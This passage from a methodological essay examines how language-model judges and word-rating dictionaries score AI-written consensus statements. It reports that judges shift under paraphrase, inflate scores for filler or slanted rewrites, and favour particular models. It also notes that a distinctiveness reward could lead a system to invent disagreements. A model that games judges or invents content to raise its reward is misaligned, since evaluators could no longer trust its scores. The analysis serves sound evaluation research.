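Several of these controls use a language model as judge, and its verdicts may depend on style. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested 29 measures of peer-review content. They used 674 human reviews and 4,044 language-model rewrites meant to change the wording but keep every judgement and argument. Annotators checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged that the two versions gave a paper's author equivalent feedback.

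For each measure, Amirshahi and colleagues calculated the change in score from the original to the rewrite. They tested whether scores shifted systematically and used an equivalence test to check whether the average shift was small enough to ignore, which they defined as less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 measures shifted systematically, and only six passed the equivalence test.

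The direction of the shift varied. One overall score out of 100 rose by 5.6 points, but scores on measures that compare a review with a human-written one tended to fall, including a rating of analytical depth that dropped by 1.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale. The six measures that passed mostly count or identify specific content, such as criticisms and actionable suggestions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that such judgements are more stable than broad impressions of quality.

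The evidence is weaker for the six measures than for the other 23. Repeating the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures, but three of the five that changed were among the six. The equivalence margin also widens with a measure's noise, so a noisy measure can pass more easily than a stable one. For example, a relevance score failed the equivalence test after an average shift of only 0.012 on a five-point scale.

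The same design can check the paraphrase control if the tester sets the margin in advance, perhaps at 5% of the distance between floor and ceiling. With the earlier floor of 0.04 and ceiling of 0.54, the margin would be 0.025. If paraphrasing changes the drop by −0.010 on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.016 to −0.004, the effect is real but too small to matter, because the interval excludes zero and lies within the margin.

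Xu and colleagues found larger problems when they tried to inflate scores. They took texts from seven collections of reviews, summaries and answers, and rephrased them, added filler, or made their opinions more positive, negative, neutral or extreme. None of these changes added relevant information. Four model judges had the highest correlations with human ratings on most of the collections with such ratings, but the changes significantly raised the scores they gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. GEM's scores rose in seven tests, and the scores from both versions of TVD-MI rose in none.

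The original TVD-MI's zero out of 30 may partly reflect insensitivity. A score that hardly responds to anything would also pass, and the original failed to drop significantly in 15 of 37 tests in which the text had become worse. The claim-by-claim version failed only three of those tests, so its resistance to manipulation probably isn't just insensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a direct judge but not as part of this score, which suggests that comparing the right reference with a wrong one makes manipulation harder.

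Some of the degraded texts resembled blind statements, because a model wrote them from limited context, such as a paper's abstract, the opening of a news article or the question alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them above the originals by 0.28 standard deviations for news summaries and 1.18 for answers to medical questions. The medical result may partly reflect real quality, because a capable model can sometimes write a better answer from the question alone than the original. That explanation doesn't apply to blind consensus statements, because a model can't learn what these participants think from the issue alone.

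Judges can also favour particular models. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, at first with a GPT model as the only judge. When GPT and Gemini models had both written statements, the win rates varied considerably depending on which model had written which statement in the comparison. Low and colleagues therefore switched to one Gemini model to generate all the text and added a Claude model as a second judge.

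The judges compared each method's statement with a simple baseline statement from the point of view of each agent's user. Low and colleagues counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the two statements switched order. For a method that told the model to be specific, the GPT judge chose the new statement in 26% of these verdicts and the Claude judge chose it in 87%. The average, about 57%, is far from both results. If the researchers had used only one judge, they would have reached a confident conclusion that depended on which judge they picked.

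In a distinctiveness test, the same model should write both the blind and informed statements, and at least two judges from other model families should score them. These controls cannot fully protect a ceiling set by human-written statements, because a judge may prefer machine-written prose. Having one model rewrite all the statements in the same style reduces this problem but reintroduces the drawbacks of paraphrasing.

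### Concreteness scores measure something else

A dictionary of rated words avoids the need for a judge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used one to score descriptions in a game with groups of 24 players, some human and some AI agents. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired players tried to converge on a description of the same abstract shape. The dictionary rates about 40,000 English words from 1 to 5 for how far they refer to things people can perceive, and a description's score is the average rating of its words.

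The final descriptions averaged 2.99 when an eighth of the players were agents and 2.72 when three-quarters were. The first group used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the second used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Chen and colleagues report a significant difference, but each condition seems to have had only one group. The players in a group had spent 40 rounds adapting to one another, so their descriptions were not independent, and part of the difference could reflect what one group happened to settle on.

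Concreteness also differs from distinctiveness. If two groups settled on "a sitting rabbit", the description would be concrete, but readers couldn't tell which group had written it. The same can happen with consensus statements. The word ratings and fit scores in the next table are invented, with ratings given only for the main words.

| Statement | Word ratings | Concreteness | Fit with commuters | Fit with residents | Pool-swap drop |
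|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cameras and signs on every road into the city. | cameras 5, signs 4.5, road 5, city 4.5 | 4.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Nobody should have to pay for a distance they did not choose. | pay 3.5, distance 3, choose 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The first statement is full of visible details, but either pool might have written it. The second, which appeared in the first section, is vague but distinctive. Ranking the two by concreteness would put the first statement higher, even though the second is more informative about what the commuters think.

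The dictionary score also doesn't account for how the words fit together. "Put no cameras or signs on any road into the city" would score about the same as the first statement. The specificity rubric that Ravi and colleagues use covers the whole statement, but it doesn't account for the other pool either.

### Reporting distinctiveness with endorsement and faithfulness

Any distinctiveness score, including a retrieval score, should appear next to endorsement and a measure of *faithfulness*, such as the number of the statement's claims that the opinions support. The table gives invented results for three statements offered to the commuters.

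| Statement | Endorsement | Claims supported | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 3 of 3 | 0.82 |
| C with the invented station car park | 80% | 3 of 4 | 0.86 |
| The remark about the neighbour at the hospital | 35% | 1 of 1 | 0.90 |

Choosing by placement alone would select the remark about the neighbour, which is accurate but not something the commuters agreed on, so endorsement rules it out. Endorsement would not rule out the car park, because most commuters would be happy with it. Only the check on claims shows that nobody asked for it.

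One of the ten methods in Low and colleagues' comparison shows the risk of selecting for a single property. Agents wrote candidate statements, each based on one user's opinion, and a judge picked the one that people could most easily disagree with. These statements won 13% of comparisons with the baseline according to the GPT judge and 11% according to the Claude judge, compared with 20% and 37% when the agents' rankings picked the winner from the same candidates. They were not clearly more useful to a policymaker either, scoring 1.9 and 1.2 on a five-point scale of actionability, compared with 1.8 and 1.5 for the statements chosen by ranking. Distinctiveness is a different property from being easy to disagree with, but selecting for either one alone leaves out whether the group accepts the statement.

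Low and colleagues also conclude that there is a trade-off between statements that agents recognise as their users' views and statements concrete enough to act on. Its size depends on the judge. With the GPT judge, the platform's own voting system won 62% of comparisons, against 26% for the method that asked for specificity. With the Claude judge, the gap was much smaller, at 93% against 87%. Both judges rated the specific statements much higher for actionability. The comparison covered only ten deliberations and no users voted on the statements, so it does not show how much less people would endorse more specific ones.

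A developer can set minimum levels for endorsement and faithfulness, and use distinctiveness only to choose among the statements that meet them. If distinctiveness also serves as a training reward, as retrieval scores have for image captions, the reward should stop increasing once the statements differ as much as the pools do. In the library example, System 1 would then get no extra reward for inventing a disagreement between the commuters and the residents.
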